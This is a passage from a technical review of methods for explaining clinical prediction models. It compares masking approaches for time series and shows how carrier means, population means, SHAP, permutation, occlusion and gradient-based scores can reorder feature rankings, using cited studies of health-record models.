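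In one simulation, only one of three variables mattered at any time. Dynamask marked 32% of the inputs as important, close to the true share of one third, while integrated gradients, a gradient-based method, marked 87%.

Step 4 uses gradients, which are computed by working backwards through the model. A hospital that can only submit records to a purchased model and read its output can't fit a mask this way, but it could still use KernelSHAP.

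Redundancy also makes the result partly arbitrary. For the patient with codes A, B and C, the smallest record that keeps the risk at 0.88 contains C and either A or B. The two solutions are equally good, so the details of the optimization may determine whether A or B is marked by the mask and which one appears irrelevant.

### Fixed and learned replacements

Dynamask replaces hidden values with an average of the same variable at nearby times. *Multimodal Interpretable Data-Driven Models for Early Prediction of Antimicrobial Multidrug Resistance* (2024), a clinical application, uses such a simple moving average. When a measurement is stable, the average is almost equal to the value it replaces, as the previous value would be. The mask can therefore show a constantly fast heart rate as unimportant even when the predicted risk depends on it.

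Enguehard (2023), in *Learning Perturbations to Explain Time Series Predictions*, raises a related objection about repeating patterns. If a signal has regular spikes, smoothing one away creates an unusual gap, and the model may respond to the gap. A better replacement would be another ordinary spike. Enguehard's method, ExtremalMask, therefore trains a small recurrent network to generate the replacements while it fits the mask. Its objective is

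λ₁ × total mask weight + λ₂ × total size of the replacements + prediction error.

Without the penalty on the replacements, the network could copy the original record, and the mask could then hide everything without changing the prediction. In simulated data, cutting this penalty to a tenth of its usual strength reduced recall, a measure of how much of the relevant data the mask finds, from 0.75 to 0.08.

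Enguehard also tested masks on a network that predicts death in hospital from 48 hours of MIMIC-III data. The table gives the average fall in the probability of the predicted outcome after hiding the 20% of measurements that each mask ranked highest.

| Replacement used to fit the mask | Fall when the test sets hidden values to zero | Fall when the test uses the patient's own average |
|---|---|---|
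| Patient's local average (Dynamask) | −0.001 | 0.000 |
| Always zero | 0.096 | 0.014 |
| Learned from past and future values | 0.109 | 0.015 |
| Learned from past values only | 0.122 | 0.018 |

Enguehard concludes that learned replacements are better than fixed ones, but most of the improvement over Dynamask comes from switching to zero, which in these standardized data is the average over all patients. Enguehard explains that many measurements vary little within a patient, so replacing them with the patient's own average hides very little. The comparison with Dynamask is therefore weaker evidence for learning the replacements than it appears. *Explaining Time Series via Contrastive and Locally Sparse Perturbations* (2024) extends the idea of learned replacements by training them to move each record towards contrasting examples in the data.

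Enguehard also points out that masks like these do not show whether a measurement raised or lowered the predicted risk.

### A comparison in children's intensive care

Ho and colleagues compared a learned mask with KernelSHAP on data from 9,855 intensive-care stays at Children's Hospital Los Angeles, about 4% of which ended in death. Their LSTM updated its estimate of each child's risk of death every hour from 398 inputs, including vital signs, laboratory results and drugs, but no diagnoses. Twelve hours after admission, the model's AUROC was 0.93.

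The network received the change in each input since the previous hour instead of the input's current value. Setting an input to zero therefore means "no change", which is realistic for most inputs at most times. However, hiding one change also shifts the values that later changes imply. If a child's heart rate rises from 100 to 130 and then returns to 100, hiding only the rise leaves a record in which it falls from 100 to 70.

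The Learned Binary Mask hides as few changes as possible while driving every hourly prediction to nearly zero. The final weights must be exactly 0 or 1 because half a chest X-ray, for example, has no meaning. Gradients can't optimize such weights directly, so the method first allows fractional weights, with a penalty for values far from both 0 and 1. It then works backwards from the last hour, tries several cut-offs for each hour, and hides the changes whose weights fall below the best cut-off. The search stops once every prediction is below 0.05, or after three passes.

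This goal treats redundant evidence differently than Dynamask's does. The mask would have to hide all three of the patient's codes (A, B and C) to bring the risk below 0.05, so it would mark both A and B.

Ho and colleagues used KernelSHAP to divide each hour's prediction among that hour's inputs, so earlier events received no credit for delayed effects. They used the mask to find changes anywhere in the stay that supported the whole series of predictions.

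Averaged over 2,008 test stays, the two methods shared 39 of their 50 top-ranked inputs, compared with about six for two random lists.

| | KernelSHAP | Learned Binary Mask |
|---|---|---|
| Vital signs in the top 50 | 30 | 32 |
| Laboratory results in the top 50 | 5 | 12 |
| Drugs in the top 50 | 10 | 4 |
| Median time per patient | 0.95 minutes | 4.60 minutes |

The overlap is encouraging, but both methods replaced inputs with zero, so they could share errors. The mask can mark only inputs that changed, which also favours vital signs because staff record them often.

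Ho and colleagues attribute the difference in drugs to KernelSHAP's ability to credit a dose that stayed the same. This is puzzling, because an unchanged dose is already entered as zero. Replacing it with zero can't change the prediction, so its exact Shapley value should be zero. Sampling error or a detail of their modified software may explain why KernelSHAP credits it.

The explanations often made clinical sense. For a three-year-old girl with bleeding inside the skull, KernelSHAP ranked the pressure in her skull third among the inputs behind a 15-hour rise in risk. But the researchers attributed that rise to 188 of the 398 inputs, far too many for a doctor to review at the bedside. Among children with sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, 13 of the 15 most distinctive inputs matched medical expectations. Several were antibiotics, and Ho and colleagues warn that these may stand out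 only because children with sepsis receive them more often.

The study did not test how stable the explanations were. A tiny change in an input could flip a mask entry from 0 to 1, although averaging over many hours would smooth out some flips.

### Sufficient and necessary parts of a history

Part of a history is sufficient if the model makes nearly the same prediction from that part alone. It is necessary if removing it changes the prediction. A part can have one property without the other, as in the example of the patient with codes A, B and C.

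| Part of the record | Risk from this part alone | Risk without this part |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.27 | 0.88 |
| C | 0.50 | 0.27 |
| A and B | 0.27 | 0.50 |
| A and C | 0.88 | 0.27 |

C is necessary for the original risk of 0.88 but not sufficient. A and C together are sufficient, but A is not necessary because B could replace it. Dynamask and ExtremalMask look for sufficient parts of the input, while the Learned Binary Mask looks for a part whose removal destroys the prediction.

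Ma, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Sufficiency*, argue that masks optimized for sufficiency can mark data that the model doesn't need. They define the probability of sufficiency as the chance that the marked data alone preserve the predicted class, among cases where removing those data changes it. The probability of necessity is the chance that removing the marked data changes the class, among cases where those data alone preserve it. In both definitions, removed data are replaced with random values drawn to match the training data's average and spread for each variable and time step.

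The TimePNS method first learns a mask that preserves the prediction. It also trains a second network to represent the series as a set of hidden factors and to learn how these influence each other over time. TimePNS then changes one factor at one time step, computes the effect on later steps, converts the result back into a time series and runs the original model on it. The drop in the model's confidence is the factor's necessity score, which TimePNS uses to refine the mask.

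Carrying the change forward deals with one common form of redundancy, because later readings no longer reveal the removed value. But TimePNS still scores the factors one at a time. If either of two unrelated factors were enough for the prediction, both would get a score of zero, just as A and B do when an analyst deletes them separately.

Ma and colleagues illustrate the difference with a recording from an epilepsy data set. Three methods each marked half of the time steps, and each marked half preserved the prediction.

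| Method | Fall in confidence after removing the marked half |
|---|---|
| TimeX | 0.001 |
| TimeX++ | 0.514 |
| TimePNS | 0.740 |

The half that TimeX left unmarked was evidently sufficient as well. In a broader test, Ma and colleagues removed only the data on which TimePNS disagreed with TimeX or TimeX++. Removing the data that only TimePNS had marked affected the prediction more in five of six comparisons. However, TimePNS takes a lot of computation because of its repeated interventions.

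A search for data necessary to the prediction can also find almost nothing if the record is highly redundant, as the 81-year-old's in the Stanford palliative-care study may have been. A doctor would learn more about such a patient from a part of the record that is sufficient for the prediction, as long as the doctor knows that other parts might have been sufficient too.

### Removing meaningful segments

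In a finely sampled signal, much of the redundancy is between neighbouring time steps, and removing a whole segment avoids this kind of redundancy. *SHAPEX* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) chooses the segments by their shape. It learns a small set of "shapelets", short patterns such as the main spike of a heartbeat, that help tell the classes apart. It then finds the stretches of a new recording that match each shapelet and computes Shapley values for them. It replaces a removed stretch with a straight line between the values at its two ends, which avoids the abrupt jump that zeros would create.

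Working with segments greatly reduces the number of combinations to test. Ten segments have only 1,024 combinations, compared with 2²¹⁶ for the 216 voltages in one heartbeat from the electrocardiogram study described earlier. ShapeX reduces the number further by combining each segment only with those connected to it.

Huang and colleagues tested ShapeX on electrocardiograms whose main spikes were labelled as the relevant part. Zhang, Frazzetto and colleagues (2026) later used the same data in *CoLaX* to test a method that also accounts for the rest of the recording. AUPRC here measures how well a method's scores separate relevant time steps from the others.

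| Method | AUPRC | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamask | 0.328 | 0.525 | 0.108 |
| TimeX++ | 0.660 | 0.726 | 0.460 |
| ShapeX | 0.723 | 0.840 | 0.696 |
| CoLaX | 0.741 | 0.765 | 0.674 |

ShapeX's advantage over older methods may be weaker evidence about the classifier than it seems. When Huang and colleagues skipped the segment step and used the strength of the shapelet match as the score, AUPRC fell only to 0.698, although recall dropped to 0.385. The shapelets are trained on the correct labels, and computing the match does not require running the classifier. Much of the AUPRC may therefore reflect where the classes differ, whether or not this classifier uses those differences. A test on 112 other data sets provides better evidence. Huang and colleagues removed the lowest-scored time steps first, and the classifier's AUROC stayed highest, on average, when they used ShapeX's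 scores.

CoLaX handles a different kind of interaction, where the meaning of a pattern depends on the whole recording. For example, a spike in heart rate may mean different things during exercise and at rest. CoLaX uses a summary of the full recording to adjust how strongly each pattern counts, both overall and at each time step. It then takes the stretches above a threshold as segments and computes their Shapley values from the original classifier's outputs. On four simulated data sets, CoLaX had an average AUPRC of 0.888, compared with 0.637 for a version that gave each pattern the same weight in every recording.

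The choice of segments limits what such a method can discover. CoLaX never removes time steps outside its candidate segments and gives these time steps a score of zero. If a classifier relied on an artefact at the end of a recording and no segment covered it, the explanation would show the artefact as irrelevant.

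## How weighting by prevalence or value changes the ranking

A removal score usually describes one patient. To rank the features a model relies on across a hospital, an analyst has to combine thousands of these scores into one number per feature, and the way they are combined can reverse the ranking. Two averages are common for event codes. The carrier mean averages the score over patients whose records contain the code, while the population mean averages it over all patients.

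### Carriers or everyone

Deleting a code from a record that doesn't contain it changes nothing, so every non-carrier has a score of f(x) − f(x) = 0. If n of N people carry the code, the scores of all N people therefore add up to the same total as those of the n carriers, and

population mean = total / N = (n / N) × (total / n) = prevalence × carrier mean.

This holds exactly for any model. The table illustrates this with three codes in an invented model that predicts 100,000 patients' risk of dying within a year. The last column shows how much the sum of all predicted risks falls when the analyst deletes the code from every record.

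| Code | Carriers | Carrier mean | Population mean | Fall in predicted deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metastatic cancer | 200 | 0.30 | 0.0006 | 60 |
| Heart failure | 5,000 | 0.08 | 0.004 | 400 |
| Hypertension | 35,000 | 0.02 | 0.007 | 700 |

Metastatic cancer ranks first by carrier mean and last by population mean, and hypertension does the opposite. A doctor who wants to know how much a code typically matters for patients who have it needs the carrier mean. The population mean suits a health planner who wants to know which code accounts for most of the predicted deaths. If a report describes hypertension only as the model's "most important feature", the doctor will probably misread it.

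The population mean depends on where the analyst computes it. With the other figures unchanged, metastatic cancer would overtake hypertension once its prevalence exceeded 0.007 / 0.30, or 2.3%. In a cancer clinic where 20% of patients have the metastatic cancer code, the code's population mean would be 0.06. The carrier mean doesn't automatically change with the number of carriers, but it can also differ between hospitals because carriers may have different other illnesses.

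An analyst can also average over only the patients whom the model flags. Suppose the 1,000 patients with the highest predicted risks include 150 with metastatic cancer, 200 with heart failure and 400 with hypertension. If the carrier means stay the same, the averages over this group are 0.045, 0.016 and 0.008, so metastatic cancer ranks first again. This is the useful ranking for a team that sees only flagged patients.

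### The comparison with attributable risk

Epidemiologists do a similar calculation with real outcomes. The population attributable risk of a condition is the overall risk minus the risk among people without the condition. Suppose 35% of people have hypertension, and 6.4% of them die within a year, compared with 4.4% of everyone else. The overall risk is then 5.1%, and the population attributable risk is 5.1 − 4.4 = 0.7 percentage points. This equals the prevalence times the difference in risk, 0.35 × 2.0 = 0.7. Dividing it by the overall risk gives the population attributable fraction, about 14%.

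The comparison helps readers interpret a population ranking. A condition can have a large attributable fraction without being especially dangerous to the people who have it, because a mild risk that many people share can account for more deaths than a severe risk that few people have.

However, the two quantities can differ widely for the same condition. Deleting the hypertension code leaves the patient's prescriptions for blood-pressure drugs in place, and the model may infer the condition from them. The code's population mean would then be well below 0.007. The simple comparison of death rates, by contrast, includes the effects of other differences between the two groups, such as age, which deletion holds fixed.

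When a prediction requires two codes together, deleting either one removes the same predicted deaths, so adding the two effects counts those deaths twice. Attributable fractions can add up to more than 100% for the same reason.

### When the absence of a code earns credit

The formula fails for SHAP with a background sample, which is a set of other people whose records supply the replacement values. Suppose a heart failure code adds w to the predicted risk, whatever else is in the record, and a share p of the background sample has the code. The code then adds wp to the sample's average predicted risk. SHAP scores the code relative to that average, so it gets w(1 − p) for a person who has it and −wp for a person who doesn't. Not having heart failure therefore counts as a reason for a lower risk.

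If the analyst averages these scores over people like those in the background sample, the result is

p × w(1 − p) − (1 − p) × wp = 0

for every code, however important. Analysts therefore usually average absolute values, which gives

p × |w|(1 − p) + (1 − p) × |w|p = 2|w|p(1 − p).

For a rare code, this is almost twice the population mean under deletion. The two are equal when half the population has the code, and the SHAP value is lower for more common codes. The table adds a fourth code, a routine blood test that 80% of patients have had, and assumes that the codes' effects are additive.

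| Code | Prevalence | Carrier mean | Population mean, deletion | Mean absolute SHAP value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine blood test | 0.80 | 0.02 | 0.016 | 0.0064 |
| Hypertension | 0.35 | 0.02 | 0.007 | 0.0091 |
| Heart failure | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.004 | 0.0076 |
| Metastatic cancer | 0.002 | 0.30 | 0.0006 | 0.0012 |

The blood test falls from first place to third. Most people have had the test, so having it barely distinguishes a patient from the average person. If the background is instead a record with no codes, the absence of a code receives no attribution, and SHAP matches deletion in this example.

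In *Predictive Value of Early Autism Detection Models*, Engelhard, Henao and colleagues (2023) predicted later autism diagnoses from health records that a US hospital system had collected before each child's first birthday. As is usual, they measured a predictor's importance by its mean absolute SHAP value over the whole test set. Only 363 of the 18,032 children in that set were autistic, so about 98% of the values in each average came from children without a diagnosis. Their model is a Cox regression, in which the log of the risk is a weighted sum of the predictors. If the SHAP values are on that scale and the background sample resembles the test set, each yes-or-no code scores 2|w|p(1 − p), where w is the code's weight and p is the proportion of children who have it. A code found almost only in autistic children would therefore have a small score because it is rare.

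Engelhard and colleagues then added up the scores within groups of predictors, such as diagnoses and medications. A sum favours large groups. For example, 500 codes with an average score of 0.0001 total 0.05, while ten codes with an average of 0.002 total 0.02. Taking absolute values before adding also hides opposing effects. If two diagnoses change the same child's score by +0.05 and −0.04, their net effect is +0.01, but they add 0.09 to the group's total.

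### Three rankings of one Dutch model

Permutation also weights codes by prevalence, unlike regression coefficients. Shuffling a yes-or-no code changes a record only if the record receives the opposite value, which happens to an average share 2p(1 − p) of records, where p is the code's prevalence. In the example, shuffling changes 45.5% of records for hypertension but only 0.4% for metastatic cancer.

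Markus, Fridgeirsson and colleagues compared all three methods on one model in *Explaining patient-level prediction models using permutation feature importance and SHAP*. They used records of 289,082 Dutch patients aged 60 or over who visited a general practitioner, 1.9% of whom died within 90 days. The model was a logistic regression with 50 features and an AUROC of 0.78. The three methods' top-five lists contained nine different features between them.

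| Feature | Rank by coefficient | Rank by permutation | Rank by SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temozolomide (for brain tumours), past year | 13 | 4 | 11 |
| Goserelin (for prostate and breast cancer), past 30 days | 45 | 27 | 4 |

Prevalence probably doesn't explain all of this reordering. An infected corneal ulcer, presumably a rare condition, was in the top two on all three lists, although prevalence weighting should push rare conditions down. For permutation, the reason may be that Markus and colleagues scored features by the fall in plain accuracy, which depends on the decision threshold. If the threshold was 50%, very few patients in this population would have been near it, so a feature would have needed a very strong effect to change the accuracy.

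Markus and colleagues based their SHAP ranking on averages over random samples of 1,000 patients, and a code with a prevalence of 0.1% would have about one carrier per sample. They ranked features by absolute value but did not specify whether they took absolute values before or after averaging. If they took them after averaging, the positive and negative scores would largely have cancelled, and the ranking would mostly reflect sampling error. They did not list the features' prevalences, which readers would need to tell these explanations apart.

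### Noise in rare codes

Ranking by carrier mean tends to put unreliable scores at the top. The standard error of a carrier mean is s/√n, where s is the standard deviation of the score among the n carriers. If s is 0.10, the standard error is 0.007 for a code with 200 carriers and 0.05 for a code with four. If 1,000 codes have four carriers each and no effect on average, the largest of their carrier means will typically be about 0.16, twice the score of heart failure in the example.

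Some of the noise enters during training, and averaging over more test patients can't remove it. If 20% of patients have the outcome, the chance that all four carriers of an irrelevant code have it is 0.2⁴, or 0.0016. Among 2,000 such codes, this will happen to about three. A flexible model may learn to associate these three codes with very high risk, and deletion will then correctly show that it does.

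Ranking by the population mean keeps rare codes near the bottom. If four of 100,000 people have a code, its population mean can't exceed 0.00004, even if deleting it lowers each carrier's risk from 1 to 0. This keeps rare codes with spurious effects from ranking high, but it also hides rare codes with large, genuine effects.

In *Deep learning-based prediction of one-year mortality in Finland*, Vabalas, Hartonen and colleagues (2024) found that rarer features had higher Shapley values. They trained a recurrent network on registry data covering the whole Finnish population, with 8,530 features that could occur at any point in a person's history, such as diagnoses, drug purchases and changes in social benefits. The network predicted death within a year with an AUROC of 0.944. The Shapley values came from comparing each prediction with a baseline that contained none of these features.

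With an empty baseline, a feature's attribution is zero for anyone who lacks it. A feature with a prevalence of 0.1% would then need 100 times the carrier mean of a feature with a prevalence of 10% to match its population mean. Higher averages for rare features would therefore be surprising in population means, which suggests that these averages covered carriers only. Vabalas and colleagues think that rare features reflect more distinctive changes in a person's life or health. This is plausible, but they averaged absolute values, so noise could account for part of the pattern.

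Averaging absolute values prevents random errors from cancelling. Suppose a sampling method such as KernelSHAP scores a feature that the model ignores, and the patients' scores have random errors with a standard deviation of 0.001. The signed average over many patients will be close to zero, but the average absolute score will be about 0.0008, higher than the population mean of metastatic cancer under deletion. Signed averages, however, let real effects in opposite directions cancel. Publishing both averages would reveal either problem.

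### Minimum counts

Most studies deal with noisy rare codes by considering only those found in a minimum number of patients. In *Enhancing heart failure treatment decisions*, Zhang, Golbus and colleagues (2024) trained models to predict which patients with heart failure would need a transplant or a mechanical pump, using 8,438 codes from only 300 patients. One model learned a weight between −1 and 1 for each code, and 2,336 codes had weights above 0.1. To exclude coincidences, the researchers considered only codes found in at least 30 patients, which left 17. The model still used all 8,438 codes. Chronic kidney disease ranked first on the shortened list, with a weight of 0.954, followed by hypotension at 0.943.

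The list agrees with medical knowledge, and cardiologists reviewed it. But the cut-off had already removed more than 99% of the codes that the model weighted heavily, and every remaining code had a prevalence of at least 10%. Common complications of heart failure were likely to remain. The agreement is therefore weak evidence about the other 2,319 codes, which can still affect the model's predictions.

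Rao, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *A transformer-based survival model for prediction of all-cause mortality*, used a percentage instead. They tested their model, TRisk, which predicts deaths among people with heart failure, on patients in England and at a hospital in Boston. They analysed only codes that appeared in at least 1% of patients, "to ensure statistical reliability". A percentage doesn't ensure this, because reliability depends on how many patients have the code.

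| Study | Cut-off | Approximate minimum number of carriers |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 30 patients | 30 of 300 |
| Vabalas and colleagues, top 100 features | 0.1% | 70 of the 70,000 people used for the scores |
| Rao and colleagues, England | 1% | 990 of 99,382 |
| Rao and colleagues, Boston | 1% | 130 of 13,060 |

If scores varied equally among patients in the two places, standard errors would be almost three times as large for the least common codes on the Boston list as for the least common codes on the English list. In the English data, a code with a prevalence of 0.1% would still have about 99 carriers, enough for a fairly precise carrier mean if s is 0.10. The rule would also have excluded metastatic cancer in the invented example, leaving heart failure at the top of the carrier ranking.

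An analyst can avoid a sharp cutoff by publishing confidence intervals, as Rao and colleagues also did, or by shrinking each carrier mean towards zero. One simple rule multiplies the mean by n/(n + 30), where n is the number of carriers. A mean of 0.40 from four patients becomes 0.05, while a mean of 0.30 from 200 patients becomes 0.26. The 30 is arbitrary, but the rule doesn't drop a code with 29 carriers while keeping one with 30.

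Features removed by a cut-off before training, as in the Stanford palliative-care study, can't influence any prediction. When researchers apply a cut-off only to the published list, the codes left off the list may still affect predictions for individual patients.

### Which average did TRisk use?

Rao and colleagues write that they averaged the contribution scores "across the cohort", which sounds like a population mean. Yet cardiac arrest and cancer that had spread to the lung were the top two conditions in both countries. About 48% of the English patients had atrial fibrillation, a common heart rhythm disorder. If 2% had a record of cardiac arrest, the mean score among those patients would have to be more than 24 times the mean among patients with atrial fibrillation for cardiac arrest to rank higher by population mean.

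The averages therefore probably covered carriers only. The results by age almost certainly did, because the researchers grouped people by their age when the code first appeared, and non-carriers have no such age. This affects one of the study's main conclusions, that cancers and liver failure are "underappreciated" risk factors in heart failure. A ranking based on carriers can show that these illnesses greatly raise the predicted risk of death for people who have them, but not that they account for more of the predicted deaths than common conditions such as atrial fibrillation.

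### Medians and selected samples

Nigo, Rasmy and colleagues (2024), in *Deep learning model for personalized prediction of positive MRSA culture*, advise readers to use their contribution scores mainly to explain individual predictions, not to infer risk factors for the population. Their recurrent network predicts whether a patient will test positive within two weeks for MRSA, a bacterium that resists many antibiotics. It had an AUROC of 0.911 in Houston and 0.859 in Boston. They still published the median scores of frequent features. Some diagnoses with high scores, such as boils and abscesses, are well-known signs of MRSA, but the scores for earlier antibiotics were hard to interpret.

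The warning is sensible partly because a median can hide strong effects. Over a whole population, the median deletion score is zero for any code that fewer than half of the people have. Over carriers only, the median doesn't reflect strong effects in a minority. If a code has no effect for 60% of its carriers and raises the risk by 0.30 for the other 40%, the median is 0 and the mean is 0.12.

The choice of sample also affects the ranking. To balance the Houston data, Nigo and colleagues combined 8,164 patients who had tested positive for MRSA with a random selection of others. As a result, about 17% of the Houston cultures were positive, compared with 1.5% in Boston. Suppose a code appears in 20% of records before a positive culture and in 5% before other cultures. Its prevalence would be about 7.5% in the Houston sample and 5.2% in Boston. With the same model and carrier mean, the code's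 population mean would therefore be almost 50% higher in the Houston sample. Balancing the sample would not raise the population means of codes unrelated to MRSA.

### Multiplying sensitivity by value

Measurements such as age have no carriers, since everyone has an age, but a similar choice arises. Consider a model in which

log-odds = constant + 0.04 × age + 1.5 × diagnosis,

where the diagnosis is 1 if present and 0 if not. For every patient, the gradient is 0.04 for age and 1.5 for the diagnosis. Occlusion replaces a value x with b and measures w(x − b), the weight times the distance from the replacement value. For an 80-year-old with the diagnosis, the scores are as follows.

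| Method | Age | Diagnosis | First |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.04 | 1.5 | Diagnosis |
| Occlusion, age replaced with 0 | 3.2 | 1.5 | Age |
| Occlusion, age replaced with 65 | 0.6 | 1.5 | Diagnosis |

The order changes when b is 42.5. The gradient measures the effect of one more year, and the occlusion scores measure the effect of being 80 instead of newborn or 65. All three are correct, but only the occlusion scores depend on this patient's age.

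Prevalence weighting is value weighting averaged over people. For a yes-or-no code, x is 1 for carriers and 0 for everyone else, so the average of w × x is w times the prevalence. Averaging over people can also make a feature with a tiny weight rank first globally. Suppose ages follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 15 years, and 5% of people have the diagnosis. The average absolute distance from the mean age is about 12 years, so age, with a weight of 0.04 per year, has an average absolute score of 0.04 × 12 = 0.48. The diagnosis, with a weight of 1.5, averages 1.5 × 0.05 = 0.075. Age ranks far higher across the population, even though the diagnosis matters more for an 80-year-old who has it when the replacement age is 65.

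Integrated gradients, the method behind the TRisk and MRSA scores, extends this calculation to nonlinear models. It averages the gradient along a straight path from a baseline input to the real one, then multiplies that average by the difference between the two inputs. For a linear model, the result is exactly w(x − b).

In their heart-failure model, Zhang and colleagues rank codes only by weight. But in their formula, a code's contribution to the log-odds is its weight multiplied by a second value, which depends on the 100 numbers that represent the code. A code with a large weight could therefore have a small effect, and a code with a positive weight could even lower the predicted risk if the second value is negative.

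Zhang and colleagues also changed two patients' records. Deleting chronic kidney disease from one record lowered the predicted risk from 0.898 to 0.865 (0.32 in log-odds), and adding it to the other raised the risk from 0.370 to 0.432 (0.26 in log-odds). These changes confirm the direction of the effect in these two cases, but readers might have expected a larger effect from a weight of 0.954 on a scale that ends at 1.

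### Units and counts

A gradient depends on the unit of measurement. The weight for age is 0.4 if the model receives age in decades and about 0.0001 if it receives age in days, although the predictions are the same. Dividing each variable by its standard deviation makes the weights more comparable. With a standard deviation of 15 years, age has a weight of 0.6 per standard deviation. But this works poorly for yes-or-no codes because it brings prevalence back into the ranking. The standard deviation of a code with prevalence p is √(p(1 − p)), which is 0.045 for metastatic cancer and 0.48 for hypertension.

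Occlusion gives the same score in any unit if the analyst also converts b. The common shortcut of multiplying the gradient by the raw value is less reliable because it implicitly sets b to zero, which can represent different quantities in different units. Suppose a model adds 0.5 to the log-odds for each degree Celsius, and a patient has a temperature of 39 °C. The shortcut gives 0.5 × 39 = 19.5. In Fahrenheit, the weight is 0.278 and the temperature is 102.2, so the shortcut gives 28.4. Setting b to a normal temperature of 37 °C, or 98.6 °F, gives 1.0 in both units.

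When an entry occurs several times in a record, the ranking can also depend on whether the method deletes one occurrence or all of them. Suppose a model adds 0.1 to the log-odds for every scan in a record and 1.5 for a cancer diagnosis, and a patient has had 21 scans. Cancer ranks first if the method deletes one scan, which lowers the log-odds by 0.1, but scans rank first if it deletes all 21, which lowers them by 2.1. The two scan scores differ even more if each additional scan adds less than the one before. For example, if the model instead adds 0.7 × ln(1 + number of scans), deleting all 21 lowers the log-odds by 2.16, but deleting one lowers them by only 0.03.

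### Combining repeated codes

When a transformer reads each entry as a separate token, a method such as integrated gradients gives each repeat of a code its own contribution. Rao and colleagues kept only the highest contribution for each code. In the scan example, this rule would give 0.1 to scans and 1.5 to cancer, while adding up the contributions would give 2.1 to scans. Keeping the highest value therefore favours codes that appear once with a strong effect, such as cardiac arrest, over prescriptions that a patient collects every month.

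The rule is also biased in the opposite direction. If the contributions of a code's entries vary around 0.10 with a standard deviation of 0.05, a single entry averages 0.10, but the highest of ten averages about 0.18. A frequently repeated code gets a higher score than an equally strong code that appears only once. If two prescriptions for the same drug contribute −0.10 and +0.02, the highest value is +0.02, although together they lower the risk.

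Summing a code's contributions avoids these problems when the aim is to measure its total effect on the model's predictions. The highest single contribution is more useful for finding the one entry a doctor should look up, so the two rules need separate rankings.

### Averaging over time

Kim, Yang and colleagues (2021) faced a similar choice in *Real-Time Clinical Decision Support Based on Recurrent Neural Networks*, with days instead of entries. Their network uses up to seven days of hospital data to predict whether a patient will develop acute kidney injury within the next seven days. Its 107 variables include static ones, such as earlier illnesses, which have the same value every day, and dynamic ones, such as blood tests and pulse, which can change daily. They trained the network on 69,081 patients at one Korean hospital, where its AUROC was 0.88, compared with 0.84 at a second hospital.

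When Kim and colleagues averaged the SHAP values over the seven days, many static variables ranked high. But some dynamic variables, including pulse rate, white blood cell count and diuretic use, moved up the ranking as the time of prediction approached.

| Variable | Score on each of days 1 to 6 | Score on day 7 | Seven-day average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier heart disease | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.020 |
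| White blood cell count | 0.005 | 0.08 | 0.016 |

Heart disease ranks first on average, although the white cell count matters four times as much on the last day. The average ranks the variables in the same order as the seven-day total, which is a reasonable measure of how much the prediction depends on each variable overall. But a doctor deciding what to check today would learn more from the last day's scores.

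Using only the last day would also introduce errors. In a separate analysis of how predictions changed with each variable's value, Kim and colleagues found that vital signs, white cell count and creatinine had their greatest effect on the day before the prediction, while albumin and haemoglobin had their greatest effect five or six days before. A table with one column per day would preserve these differences.

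### Occlusion and gradients on the same network

In *Concept-based model explanations for Electronic Health Records*, Mincu, Baur and colleagues (2020) mainly explain a network through broader medical concepts, but for comparison they also publish its occlusion and gradient rankings side by side. The network predicts acute kidney injury within 48 hours from hourly intensive-care data in MIMIC-III. Its 70,770 inputs include a presence marker for each numerical measurement, similar to the masks described earlier. The inputs below ranked highest when averaged over patients and time steps.

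| Rank | Occlusion | Score | Gradient | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Warming blanket, presence | 0.0193 | Nephrocaps (vitamins for kidney patients), presence | 0.0148 |
| 2 | Nitric oxide level, presence | 0.0177 | Intravenous sulfamethoxazole–trimethoprim (an antibiotic), presence | 0.0042 |
| 3 | Nitric oxide tank pressure, presence | 0.0176 | Admission details | 0.0038 |
| 4 | Blood urea nitrogen, presence | 0.0132 | Creatinine, value | 0.0036 |

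The full lists have 15 inputs each and share none. Creatinine appears on both, but the input on the occlusion list is the fact that staff measured it, and the input on the gradient list is the result. (The article also names urea nitrogen as an overlap, but the printed gradient list doesn't contain it.) Nine of the 15 inputs on the gradient list are prescriptions, while the occlusion list has none.

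Fourteen of the 15 inputs on the occlusion list are presence markers, and the method of averaging may explain why. Mincu and colleagues occluded a measurement by setting it to the population mean and kept the sign of the resulting change. In a linear model, the score w(x − mean) is positive for some patients and negative for others, and it averages to zero across all patients. A presence marker always changes from 1 to 0, so its scores don't cancel. The network isn't linear, so the scores for a measurement may not cancel completely, but the procedure still puts measured values at a disadvantage.

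Mincu and colleagues took the absolute values of the gradients and rescaled them at each time step, so measured values could keep their attribution. The two lists therefore differ in sign and scaling as well as in value weighting, so they don't show how much value weighting alone changed the ranking. The researchers also warn that mixing yes-or-no and numerical inputs, and the rarity of many inputs, could have affected the results. They computed scores only for features present at a given time step. The high ranks of unusual equipment, such as nitric oxide tanks, suggest that the averages also left out time steps without that equipment, which would make them carrier means.

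The two methods also disagreed about a single patient, for whom averaging over people played no part. When the patient received antibiotics, the two top-ten lists had no input in common. Only the gradient list included heart rate and breathing rate, which would happen if the patient's rates were close to the average, the replacement value. Value weighting can't explain why only the gradient list included the antibiotic vancomycin. Occlusion changes vancomycin's presence marker by exactly one unit, so in a linear model its gradient and occlusion score would be equal. The difference must come from the network's non-linear response or from the treatment of signs.

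### What a published ranking should state

A reader can interpret a ranking of features, and compare it with another, if the report gives these details:

- the population, and whether the researchers selected it to include more people with the outcome
- whether each average covers carriers, everyone, or only the patients or time steps above an alert threshold
- the number of carriers of each code, with a confidence interval for its score
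- whether the average keeps signs or uses absolute values, and at what stage the researchers took them
- the replacement value or background sample, and the unit of any gradient
- how the researchers combined repeated entries, days and groups of features
- any minimum count, how many features it removed, and whether the model still uses them.

A report can give much of this information in one sentence per feature. For heart failure in the invented model, the sentence could be: "Deleting every heart-failure code lowered the predicted one-year risk of death by an average of 0.08 among the 5,000 people with such codes, in a population of 100,000." A planner can then calculate the population mean, 0.08 × 5,000 / 100,000 = 0.004, without access to the model.

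## Testing whether the scores are faithful

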